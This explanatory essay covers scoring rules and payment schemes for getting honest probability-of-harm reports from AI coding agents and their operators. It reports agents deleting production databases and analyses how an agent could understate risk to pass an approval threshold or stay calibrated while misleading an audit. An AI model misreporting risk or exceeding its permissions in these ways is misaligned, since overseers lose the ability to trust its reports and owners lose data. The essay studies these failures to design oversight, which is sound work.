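# Eliciting honest risk estimates from AI agents and their operators

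## What is being asked when an agent or operator is asked for the probability of harm?

Eliciting a risk estimate means asking whoever knows most about an action or a product how likely it is to cause harm, and setting rewards and penalties so that they do best by answering truthfully. Meteorologists and statisticians have worked on the general problem since at least 1950, because weather forecasters face it every day. It now arises for AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or placing orders. Whoever decides which actions to allow usually knows less about them than the agent or the company running it does.

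A coding agent might ask to run a database migration, a script that moves a firm's customer records into a new layout. The agent believes there is a 2% chance that the script will destroy customer data. The engineer who approves such requests blocks any action with a reported risk above 1%. If the agent reports 2%, it cannot finish its task. If it reports 0.9%, the migration runs, and 98 times in 100 nothing happens that would reveal the lie.

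Agents have caused losses of this kind. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was allowed to change the running system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

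### Who knows what, and who gains from a low number

The overseer is the person, company or regulator that asks for the estimate and acts on it. In the migration example, the overseer is the engineer. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and may or may not have developed it. The reporter is whoever gives the estimate, whether the agent, the operator or an outside expert. The risk estimate is the number the reporter gives, and the approval threshold is the engineer's 1% cutoff.

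The agent has read the script and seen the test runs, and it may have made a mistake an hour ago that appears in no summary. The engineer sees only a request and a short justification. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable "latent" for a party that cannot observe it directly, and they describe two ways in which an AI system can know more than a human about such variables. The system may observe more, or both may receive the same data but only the system can interpret it, as when a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a person who cannot understand them. So even with the complete logs, the engineer might still know less than the agent.

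The operator may know less than the agent about tonight's script but far more about the agent, including its test results, its earlier accidents, and how many copies are running similar scripts elsewhere. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "massive information asymmetry" between AI companies, the largest operators, and outside scientists about the risk of losing control of AI systems.

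Both the agent and the operator can have an incentive to understate the probability of harm. If training rewards an agent for finished tasks, the agent gets no reward when a migration is blocked, so training will reinforce low estimates that get migrations approved, just as it reinforces anything else that gets tasks finished. This requires no malice or long-range plan. The operator earns money from deployment and often bears only part of the damage. PocketOS's customers, for example, also lost reservations and records. Cotra points to a similar imbalance at AI companies, where employees gain much more than outsiders from going faster, while a catastrophe would hurt both.

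The operator's and overseer's interests partly overlap. No operator wants to lose its own database, so it has a reason to want an accurate estimate for internal use, even if it would like to show the overseer a low one. There can also be an incentive to overstate the risk, as when training punishes an agent heavily for accidents and hardly at all for delay.

### Honest, accurate and calibrated

It is not obvious what it means for a program to believe that the probability of harm is 2%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model of the world. That model only has to account for the AI's behaviour and need not describe how the AI actually works. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an AI's belief as the answer it gives consistently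 when nobody is pressing it to lie.

A report is honest if it matches the reporter's own belief, even if that belief is wrong. On a reasonable reading, the belief is accurate if it is close to how often the same action would cause harm over many repetitions in the same circumstances. Calibration applies to a whole series of estimates. In a calibrated series, about 2% of the actions given a 2% probability of harm cause harm, and likewise for other probabilities.

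Honesty, accuracy and calibration can each occur without the other two. An agent may honestly report a 2% risk of data loss from a migration script, having missed that the script points at the live database instead of the test copy. If it often misses such things, perhaps a tenth of the migrations it rates at 2% end in lost data, so its estimates are neither accurate nor calibrated. Another agent correctly believes the risk is 2% but dishonestly reports 0.9%. If it does this habitually, its reports are also miscalibrated, because about 2% of the migrations it rates at 0.9% end in lost data. A third agent has worthless hunches, ignores them, and quotes the firm's historical loss rate for every script. Its reports are calibrated, but they reflect neither what it believes nor the risk of any particular script.

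An agent can also deliberately mislead while staying calibrated. Suppose one migration in five carries a 3% risk, the rest carry 0.25%, and the agent knows which are which. If it reports the average, 0.8%, every time, its record is perfectly calibrated and every migration passes the 1% threshold, including those with a 3% risk. An overseer who audits only calibration will find nothing wrong. This is one reason to measure discrimination as well, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Discrimination is whether an agent's confidence is higher on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails, and an agent that always reports 0.8% does no better than chance on this measure.

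Measurements also show that more accurate models are not always more honest. Ren and colleagues asked models about a fact neutrally, asked again in a setting that gave them a reason to lie, and compared the answers. Among ten leading models of early 2025, all long since superseded, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The questions concerned checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate, rather than the risks of a model's own actions, so the results apply only loosely to migrations. The method would also count an agent as honest if it shaded its risk estimates whether or not it was under pressure.

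Papers differ in what they mean by "honest". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) treats calibration as one aspect of honesty, while *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. For Friedl and colleagues, the honest answer is the single value that the agent considers most probable. That definition works for asking whether the sun shone yesterday but fails for the migration, because an agent that puts the probability of data loss at 2% and one that puts it at 0.002% would both honestly answer that the data will survive. The overseer therefore has to ask for the probability itself.

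### What the question has to fix

The question "How risky is this migration?" can be answered honestly in too many ways to be useful, so the overseer first has to specify which script will run, on which database, and how freely the agent may improvise when a step fails. In March 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs online courses, after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. An estimate based on the owner's original description of the job might well have left out that cleanup. The timing of the question also matters, because an agent may respond differently when a risk first appears than just before it acts. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risky actions, therefore stops them at both points.

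A 1% threshold only makes sense for a stated harm, because a 2% chance of garbling one address is much less serious than a 2% chance of losing every record. *AURA-Eval* grades an action by, among other things, how intense the harm is, how many people or systems it affects, and whether anyone can intercept or undo it. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues measure how often violations occur separately from how severe they are, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

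The probability also depends on the time window. Amazon's cloud service restored the DataTalks.Club data within 24 hours, so the event "the data disappears" occurred, but "the data is still missing after two days" did not. For an operator, the window also determines how many actions the estimate covers. If its agents run 100 independent migrations in a quarter, each with a 2% risk of data loss, the chance of at least one loss is 87%.

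A usable question might be, "If this script runs on the production database tonight, what is the probability that, within seven days of the run, at least one customer record will have been unrecoverable for 48 hours but would have survived if the script had not run?" The last clause names the alternative to running the script, which is harder to settle than it looks.

### Harm compared with what?

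On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines expected harm as the expected value of max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}, where U measures how well off the person is and the default is some reference action, such as doing nothing. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but the first has an expected harm of zero and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it.

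On the causal account, harm depends on what actually caused the bad outcome. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both a default level of well-being and the outcome of some alternative action. Their test for causation lets the analyst change the action while holding some facts as they actually were.

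The accounts disagree when a second cause would have produced the same harm if the first had not. Beckers and colleagues take the case of a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Similarly, suppose the migration wipes the database at 22:00 and a failing disk would have wiped it at 22:01. The migration did no harm on the simple counterfactual account, because the data would have been lost anyway. It did do harm on the causal account, because the disk in fact destroyed nothing and, with that held fixed, the data would have survived without the migration. Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate version that traces particular causal paths and gives the same result in such cases. Beckers and colleagues object that it gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the paths.

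This distinction matters little for a healthy database, but it matters more when the background risk is close to the risk under discussion. Suppose the disk is old, and the chance of losing the data this week is 1.5% without the migration and 2% with it. If the migration leaves the old danger in place and adds a little, the chance that it destroys data that would otherwise have survived is 0.5%. If it moves the records off the bad disk but brings an entirely new danger, that chance is the full 2%. Both cases are consistent with the same loss rates, but the first is below the 1% threshold and the second is above it.

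The choice of default can matter even more. Beckers and colleagues observe that withholding a tip seems to harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. They also criticise using a default *action* as the reference. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the harm comes out as zero because the doctor took the default action. An operator could exploit this without lying by declaring its standard migration procedure the default, following it, and reporting no harm.

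Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks an action when its predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. An action with a 2% risk of harm multiplies the odds by about 1.3 if the risk under abstention is 1.5%, but by about 200 if that risk is 0.01%. Applying the rule therefore requires an estimate of the risk under abstention as well as the risk of the action.

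### When honesty is easy to reward

Even a well-posed question gives nobody a reason to answer it honestly. The simplest remedy is a scoring rule, a formula that sets the reporter's reward from the report and the outcome, and it works best for someone like a rain forecaster. Four things make the forecaster's case easy:

- The forecaster cares only about the reward, and not about what people do with the forecast.
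- The forecaster cannot make it rain.
- Everyone knows by tomorrow whether it rained.
- It rains often enough for a record to build up.

Risk reporting tends to violate all four conditions. The agent's reward depends on finishing the migration as well as on the quality of its estimate, and the operator has revenue at stake. Bengio and colleagues try to restore the first condition by designing a "disinterested" predictor, which is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its predictions. Such a predictor can still be wrong, but it has no stake in finishing the migration, as the coding agent does. The coding agent also runs the script itself, so it can change the risk by taking or skipping a backup. And if its report leads the engineer to block the migration, no one will find out whether 2% was right.

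Estimates are also hard to check when harm is delayed or rare. A botched migration may corrupt records that nobody opens until an audit months later. At a 2% probability of harm, 49 migrations in 50 pass without incident, and the harms that overseers fear most are far rarer than that. A scoring rule also needs a claim that some outcome could contradict, and operators' reports about those harms often don't provide one. Cotra writes that AI companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

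## How does a scoring rule make an honest probability the best report?

Scoring a risk estimate by its distance from what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, can reward a dishonest report. Suppose the coding agent believes its migration has a 2% chance of destroying data. If it reports 2%, its penalty is 0.98 if the data is destroyed and 0.02 if the data survives, so its expected penalty is 0.0392. Reporting zero roughly halves that, to 0.02. Zero is also the best report for every other belief below 50%. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives a less extreme example, in which someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.47 for reporting 65%.

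Squaring the distance fixes the formula by making it a proper scoring rule, which means that no report has a better expected score than the reporter's own belief. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper.

### The Brier score and the log score

The squared version is the Brier score. If r is the reported probability of harm, the penalty is (1 − r)² when the harm occurs and r² when it does not. A reporter whose belief is p therefore expects a penalty of

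p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − p). It is negative while r is below p and positive once r is above p, so the expected penalty is lowest at r = p. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

The p(1 − p) part is there whatever the reporter says, because the outcome is uncertain. The (p − r)² part is the cost of misreporting. For the agent that believes 2%, the numbers are:

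| Report | Penalty if the data disappears | Penalty if it survives | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960400 | 0.000400 | 0.019600 |
| 0.9% | 0.982081 | 0.000081 | 0.019721 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.020000 |

Reporting 0.9% scores better than reporting the honest 2% whenever the data survives, which is 98 times in 100. The heavier penalty in the other two cases slightly outweighs this, so the lie worsens the average score by 0.000121. If the overseer paid $100 for a perfect score and nothing for the worst possible one, the lie would lose the agent 1.2 cents on average. An agent with any other stake in approval would readily accept that loss.

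The Brier score does at least penalise a trick that a calibration audit misses. If an agent knows which migrations carry a 3% risk and which carry 0.25%, but reports the 0.8% average every time, its expected penalty rises by 0.022² on one migration in five and by 0.0055² on the rest. The average increase is, by coincidence, also 0.000121.

Inconsistent answers also lead to a higher penalty than necessary. Suppose an agent gives 3% for "the script destroys customer records" and 1% for "the script destroys records of any kind", which cannot both be right. If it had said 2% to both questions, its total Brier penalty would have been lower whatever happened. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* shows that, for proper rules in general, any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible case.

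The log score rewards the reporter with ln r if the harm occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Both numbers are negative, and closer to zero is better. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its derivative, (p − r)/(r(1 − r)), again changes sign at r = p. Misreporting costs

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under this rule, a reporter who says zero and turns out to be wrong suffers an infinite penalty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

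*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects differences in log score to betting profits. Suppose a gambler correctly gives an event a 60% chance and someone else offers even odds. To make her money grow fastest in the long run, she should stake 20% of it each time. The logarithm of her money then grows by about 0.02 per bet on average, which is exactly how much higher her expected log score is if she reports 60% rather than 50%.

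### From weather forecasts to a general theorem

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tried to stop weather forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His version of the score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale above. In his example, ten forecasts for a period with rain on three occasions scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time, which takes no skill beyond knowing how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. The US Weather Bureau tried the method on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of the early complaints to forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

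Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow as a proof and credits I. J. Good with publishing a proof in 1952 that the log score is strictly proper. John McCarthy stated a general result in 1956 without proof. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it using convex analysis. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) credits the theorem to McCarthy, Savage (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

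McCarthy (1981) described the original problem in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman for advice and wants to hear his actual probabilities. The weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to run those whose value to the client's business exceeds their cost. McCarthy's solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business and making a fair side bet with him about the weather. The weatherman cannot change the weather, but an agent that runs the script it is rating can affect the outcome.

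The letter also mentions that Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers, which McCarthy admits he never quite understood. A yes-or-no harm has only two outcomes, and a graph is enough to settle that case. The horizontal axis is the reporter's belief p that the harm will occur, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the expected reward. Each report r has two fixed payments, one for harm and one for no harm. Its expected reward is p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second, which is a straight line in p. So a scoring rule is a set of straight lines, one for each possible report, and a reporter with belief p does best by choosing the line that is highest at p.

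The upper edge of a bundle of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it sags like a hanging chain. If the rule is proper, the line for report r is tangent to this edge at p = r. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule. The payments for report r are the heights of the curve's tangent at r, measured at p = 1 for harm and at p = 0 for no harm. If the curve has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share one line and the reporter has no reason to prefer the true one, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

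A lie lowers the reporter's expected score by the vertical gap, at the reporter's true belief, between the curve and the tangent for the false report. For a small lie, this loss is about half the curve's second derivative times the square of the lie's size. The Brier score's curve is p² − p, which has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so reporting 50.9% instead of 52% loses as much as reporting 0.9% instead of 2%. The log score's curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which has a second derivative of 1/(p(1 − p)), or 4 at a belief of 50% and 51 at 2%. Under the log score, understating the 2% risk loses about 21 times as much as understating the 52% risk by the same amount. An overseer who cares most about one range of probabilities can choose a curve that bends most sharply there.

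### Reporters who dislike risk, and reporters who want to win

So far we have assumed that the reporter values rewards in proportion to the score. Someone who dislikes gambling does not, so a proper rule no longer makes honesty best for them. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that under the usual symmetric rules, a risk-averse reporter moves a yes-or-no probability towards 50%, and moves it further the more risk-averse they are. *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) explains that this works like buying insurance, because a report of 50% earns the same whatever happens. Someone who cared only about the worst case would report 50% whatever they believed.

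The shading can be large. For the log score and a standard model of risk aversion, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller derive an exact formula in which the reported odds of harm are the believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb), where α measures the reporter's aversion to risk and b is the money at stake per unit of score. When αb = 1, a belief of 2% (odds of 1 to 49) becomes a report of 12.5% (odds of 1 to 7). A belief of 0.5% becomes a report of 6.6%, so the engineer with a 1% threshold would block a migration that should pass.

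Cutting the stakes to a tenth lowers the 12.5% to 2.8%. But this effect depends on the reporter's attitude to risk. In another standard model the size of the stakes makes no difference, and for some reporters smaller stakes make the shading worse. An overseer who knows the reporter's attitude to risk can infer the belief from the report, as Chambers and colleagues show for two common models. The overseer can also move the safe report, which is the one that earns the same whether or not harm occurs. Adding 0.98 to the Brier reward whenever harm occurs moves the safe report from 50% to 1%, so risk-averse reporters shade towards 1% instead.

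A contest for the best score gives reporters a reason to be dishonest, even if the scoring rule alone would reward honesty. Suppose two reporters both believe the migration has a 2% chance of destroying data, and only the one with the better score gets a prize. If one honestly says 2%, the other can say 1% and win whenever the data survives, which is 98% of the time. Over 20 independent migrations, a reporter who says zero every time has a two-in-three chance of a perfect score, which no honest rival can match. Contests reward extreme reports in general, and for small risks that means understating them. An overseer who hired whichever reporter had the best score last quarter would be running such a contest.

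Organisations that take forecasting seriously have made mistakes of this sort. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that forecasting competitions sometimes give people reasons to hide their best forecasts. It also proves that the scoring rule used on Good Judgement Open, CSET-Foretell and other Cultivate Labs platforms was not proper.

### Paying in lottery tickets

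In theory, one method deals with both distortions. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, replaces the sliding payment with a single fixed prize. The overseer calculates the reporter's penalty, draws a random number, and pays the prize if the penalty is smaller than the number. With the Brier penalty and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the harm occurs and 1 − r² if it does not. Because there are only two possible payments, the reporter's attitude to risk does not affect which report is best. Anyone who wants the prize should maximise their overall chance of winning, and reporting r instead of their true belief p lowers that chance by (p − r)².

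The same idea restores the incentive for honesty in a contest over a single event. The organiser awards the prize by a draw rather than to the top scorer, and each entrant's chance of winning increases linearly with their own proper score. An honest report then gives every entrant their best chance of winning. The most accurate forecaster is the most likely to win but is not certain to.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people tell the truth under lottery payment by asking them for a probability they had already been given. Students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and were told the chance that a random draw would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then had to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. All of them read that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning.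 The experiment had several versions, which differed in how much participants knew about the payment rule. Each version had about 60 participants, who each answered ten such questions.

| What participants knew about the payment rule | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
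| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| How the draw worked, but no figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

So people answered less honestly when they could see the incentives more clearly. The average false report in the first version was off by about 17 percentage points, which is too much to be an accidental mouse movement. When the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the false reports in that version fell between the true chance and 50%. In a further version, participants began with no figures and saw their winning chances after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

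Risk aversion does not seem to explain the false reports, since participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who made them. Danz and colleagues point instead to how the incentives are structured. Someone who knows the chance is 80% but reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, because (p − r)² = (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. But their chance of winning if the unlikely outcome occurs rises from 36% to 51%. One student said they kept reporting 50–50 because it gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. When another 162 people chose directly among the pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs, most still failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance.

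Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards 50%. The experiment did not test probabilities below 20%, but there are two reasons to expect a stronger pull at the probabilities that matter for risk reports. First, the pull was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%. Second, the temptation to shift a report towards 50% grows near the ends of the scale. For example, someone who believes 1% and reports 11% raises their chance of winning if the harm occurs from 2% to 21%, while their chance if it doesn't occur drops only from 99.99% to 98.79%.

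Lottery payment may still work better than the alternatives, but the evidence is mixed. Hossain and Okui found that it brought reports closer to the true probabilities in their own experiments, while Chambers and colleagues cite earlier work in which lotteries did worse than ordinary proper rules. Danz and colleagues found that showing people the figures also increased false reports under a plain quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2%. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared lottery payment and a similar method with asking people online for no reward, and found that the elaborate methods did not always produce better data.

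One response is to tell reporters that honesty is in their financial interest without showing them how payments are calculated, though Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work best when people don't examine them. They also suggest asking a coarser question with stronger incentives, such as whether the probability is above a cutoff. The engineer with the 1% threshold could offer a bet that pays $99 if the migration destroys data and costs $1 if it does not. If the probability of data loss is p, the bet's expected value is 100p − 1 dollars, so it is worth taking only if the reporter believes the risk is above 1%. A reporter who believes the risk is 2% and turns the bet down to hide it gives up $1 in expectation. Under a Brier score with the same $100 between the best and worst payments, that reporter would lose 1.2 cents in expectation by reporting 0.9%.

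The bet's convex curve bends only at 1%, so the engineer can't learn from it whether the risk is 2% or 20%. The bet also pays someone $99 if data is lost, so it shouldn't be offered to whoever runs the script.

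## Does scoring still work when the report decides whether the action goes ahead?

Unlike a rain forecast, the coding agent's report determines whether its migration runs, which causes two problems. The agent, or the operator behind it, may want approval much more than a good score, and if the migration is blocked, there is no outcome to score.

### A reporter who wants approval

To isolate the first problem, assume the engineer always learns what the script would have done, even after blocking it. The agent believes the risk is 2%, and the threshold is 1%. Under the Brier score, reporting r when you believe p worsens your expected score by (p − r)². Reporting just under 1% therefore worsens the agent's expected score by about 0.0001 of a unit, where one unit is the gap between the best and worst possible scores. Honesty is the better choice only if a unit is worth more than 10,000 times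 as much as approval. If approval is worth $50 to the operator, the engineer has to stake more than $500,000 on the score for a single migration.

With smaller stakes on the score, a report below the threshold is weak evidence that the risk is below it. If a Brier unit is worth K dollars and approval is worth g dollars, the reporter gains by understating any risk that is less than √(g/K) above the threshold. With $100 at stake on the score and only $1 on approval, this margin is ten percentage points. If the threshold is 1%, the engineer would see "just under 1%" for every migration with a risk between 1% and 11%.

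Some other rules can deter the same lie with smaller payments. Under the log score, the lie lowers the reporter's expected score by 0.0039 units, so a unit has to be worth about 256 times the gain from approval, although the log score's penalties have no upper limit. With the $99-to-$1 bet on data loss, a reporter who believes the risk is 2% gives up an expected $1 by refusing, so a total stake of 100 times the gain is enough.

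But no ordinary proper rule ensures honest reports when the believed risk is just above the threshold. The reporter gets the full gain from approval as soon as the report drops below 1%, while the expected penalty for the lie shrinks to zero as the believed risk approaches 1%. Someone who believes the risk is 1.01% can therefore always come out ahead by reporting 0.99%. The engineer can't simply lower the threshold to allow for the shading, because in the $100 example it would have to be minus 9%.

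### Charging for the private gain

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designs payments for experts who have a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks for a forecast from a relative of the hall's owner. Overseers often can't avoid relying on experts with a stake. Boutilier points out that the head of a company division may know the most about demand for a new product and may also gain influence if the company develops it.

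His solution is to make the whole of what the reporter receives, payment plus private gain, into a proper score. He proves that a payment achieves this if and only if it has the form

payment = proper score for the report − private gain from the resulting decision.

In one direction of the proof, the payment subtracts the reporter's private gain, so adding the gain back leaves an ordinary proper score. In the other direction, if the payment plus the gain is proper, it must come from a convex curve like any other proper score, and subtracting the gain gives the payment.

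For the migration, the engineer pays a Brier score and deducts $50 if it is approved. The deduction cancels the benefit of approval, so even a small Brier stake is enough to encourage an honest report. Paying an extra $50 when the migration is blocked, with no deduction for approval, has the same effect on honesty because it raises the payment by $50 in both cases.

The operator's private gain from approval may depend on the outcome. Suppose a successful migration is worth $50 to the operator, but one that destroys data costs it $150 in refunds and repairs. If the probability of data loss is p, the operator's expected gain from approval is 50 − 200p dollars, so without any payment it wants approval for every risk below 25%. If the engineer charges $48 for approval, the expected gain becomes 2 − 200p, which is positive only below 1%. This flat charge fits Boutilier's formula and needs no separate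 score, because the operator's own losses already reduce its expected gain as the risk rises. The engineer learns whether the operator puts the risk above or below 1%, but not its exact estimate.

An operator facing a $48 charge for reporting will also stay silent if the engineer approves migrations that arrive without an estimate. Boutilier addresses this problem with a "strong participation" condition, under which honest reporting leaves the reporter at least as well off as it would have been under its favourite decision. Meeting this condition can require payments as large as the biggest difference in the reporter's private gain between any two decisions. It is cheaper for the engineer to block every migration that arrives without an estimate.

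### When the gain is only roughly known

The engineer will rarely know the operator's gain exactly. Boutilier supposes that the overseer knows only that each private gain lies in a range of width δ, and that the overseer deducts an estimate that falls in that range. A reporter can then gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if the overseer always picks the same point in the range, such as the midpoint.

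So the earlier calculation still applies, but with uncertainty about the gain in place of the gain itself. If the engineer knows that approval is worth between $40 and $60, the Brier stake needed to prevent a 2% risk from being reported as 1% falls from $500,000 to $200,000, which is still hardly practical. Boutilier reduces the stake more by choosing the curve well. Only lies that change the decision hurt the overseer, so the curve needs to bend sharply only near the threshold. The bet's curve bends only there, so a stake of $2,000 is enough.

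The lies that remain profitable are also the least damaging, because they concern risks near the threshold, where the engineer has little preference between the two decisions. Boutilier bounds the overseer's loss by multiplying the size of the largest profitable lie by the rate at which the values of the two decisions diverge.

He also considers keeping the threshold secret, which weakens the incentive to lie without removing it. Secrecy would probably help little against an agent that files hundreds of requests and can work out the threshold from the answers.

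The right deduction is harder to determine for an AI agent than for an operator, whose gain is at least partly money. An agent's "gain" is whatever its training has led it to pursue, and nobody can yet estimate the dollar value of that to within $20.

### Do payments for blocked actions invite dangerous proposals?

In Boutilier's model, the reporter forecasts an event that someone else has chosen. But an AI agent or operator also chooses what to propose, so schemes that are equivalent in his model are not equivalent here.

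Suppose the engineer pays the operator $50 for every blocked script. The operator can repeatedly write scripts that are certain to wipe the database, honestly report a 100% risk, and collect $50 for each. Charging the operator $50 for each approval instead gives the same incentive to be honest and pays nothing for such scripts. But if approval is worth exactly $50 to the operator, the charge cancels the benefit of a good migration, so the operator has no reason to propose one.

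A Brier reward can cause the same trouble by itself. An honest reporter's expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero whether a script is certain to fail or certain to work. If the engineer pays $100 minus the penalty, an honest reporter earns the full $100 for a useless script.

To avoid this, an honest reporter's total payoff, including its private gain, should fall as the risk rises and reach zero by the threshold. The $48 charge does this by leaving the operator with $2 if the migration is riskless and nothing if it has a 1% risk or is blocked. An operator that can reduce the risk also keeps part of the benefit, whereas one that gets $50 whether the engineer approves or blocks has little reason to make its migration safer.

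### When nobody sees what a blocked action would have done

We now drop the assumption that the engineer always learns the outcome. Even before scoring, the question needs careful wording. Suppose the engineer asks for the probability that customer data will disappear tonight. No answer is correct, because the engineer uses the answer to decide whether to run the script. If the agent says 2%, the engineer blocks the script and the risk falls to almost nothing. If it says 0.5%, the script runs and the risk is 2%.

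Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the similar example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing and so prevents the rise. Asking for the probability of data loss *if the script runs* restores a correct answer, provided that the report affects the harm only through the decision. (A reporter who can also tamper with the outcome breaks this condition.)

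The next difficulty is what to pay when the script doesn't run. The effect of paying nothing depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the engineer charges Brier penalties, a reporter expects to lose something on any approved migration with some risk and nothing on a blocked one, so a reporter with no interest in approval will always claim more than 1%. If the engineer instead pays one unit minus the penalty, a reporter who believes the risk is 20% expects 0.80 units from claiming just under 1%, and nothing from reporting 20%, which blocks the migration.

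If a report blocks the action, the reporter should receive the penalty expected from an honest report at the 1% threshold, which is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A reporter who believes the risk is 0.5% then expects a penalty of about 0.005 from reporting honestly, which is better than being blocked. One who believes the risk is 2% expects a penalty of 0.0197 from claiming 1% to avoid the block, which is worse than being blocked. Both report on the correct side of the threshold, but every report above it receives the same penalty, whatever risk it states.

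Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists if the report fully determines the overseer's decision. In the migration example, the engineer blocks at both 2% and 20%, so there is no outcome to score and the payment can depend only on the report. If one of these reports paid more, a reporter who believed the other figure would gain by lying. To avoid rewarding the lie, both must pay the same, but then a reporter has no reason to prefer the truth.

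Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, settle for rules that are "quasi-strictly proper". Under these rules, honesty is strictly best for actions that the overseer might take and no worse than lying for the others. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to decide correctly, but not for one who also wants to know whether the blocked scripts were slightly or extremely dangerous.

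A choice between several actions gives the expert another reason to misreport. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the overseer picks whichever has the higher reported chance. An honest expert expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 on the first action. If the expert instead reports 20% for the first action and a truthful 25% for the second, the overseer picks the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19.

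Any strictly proper score that treats success and failure symmetrically gives the forecaster a reason to steer the decision towards a likely failure over a coin toss, because the failure is easier to predict. If the forecast covers a single harm whose probability is well below 50% for every option, this incentive helps the overseer, since the safest option is also the most predictable. The incentive works against the overseer when harm is likely whichever option is chosen, or when the forecast also covers many other outcomes.

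### Letting a few blocked actions through

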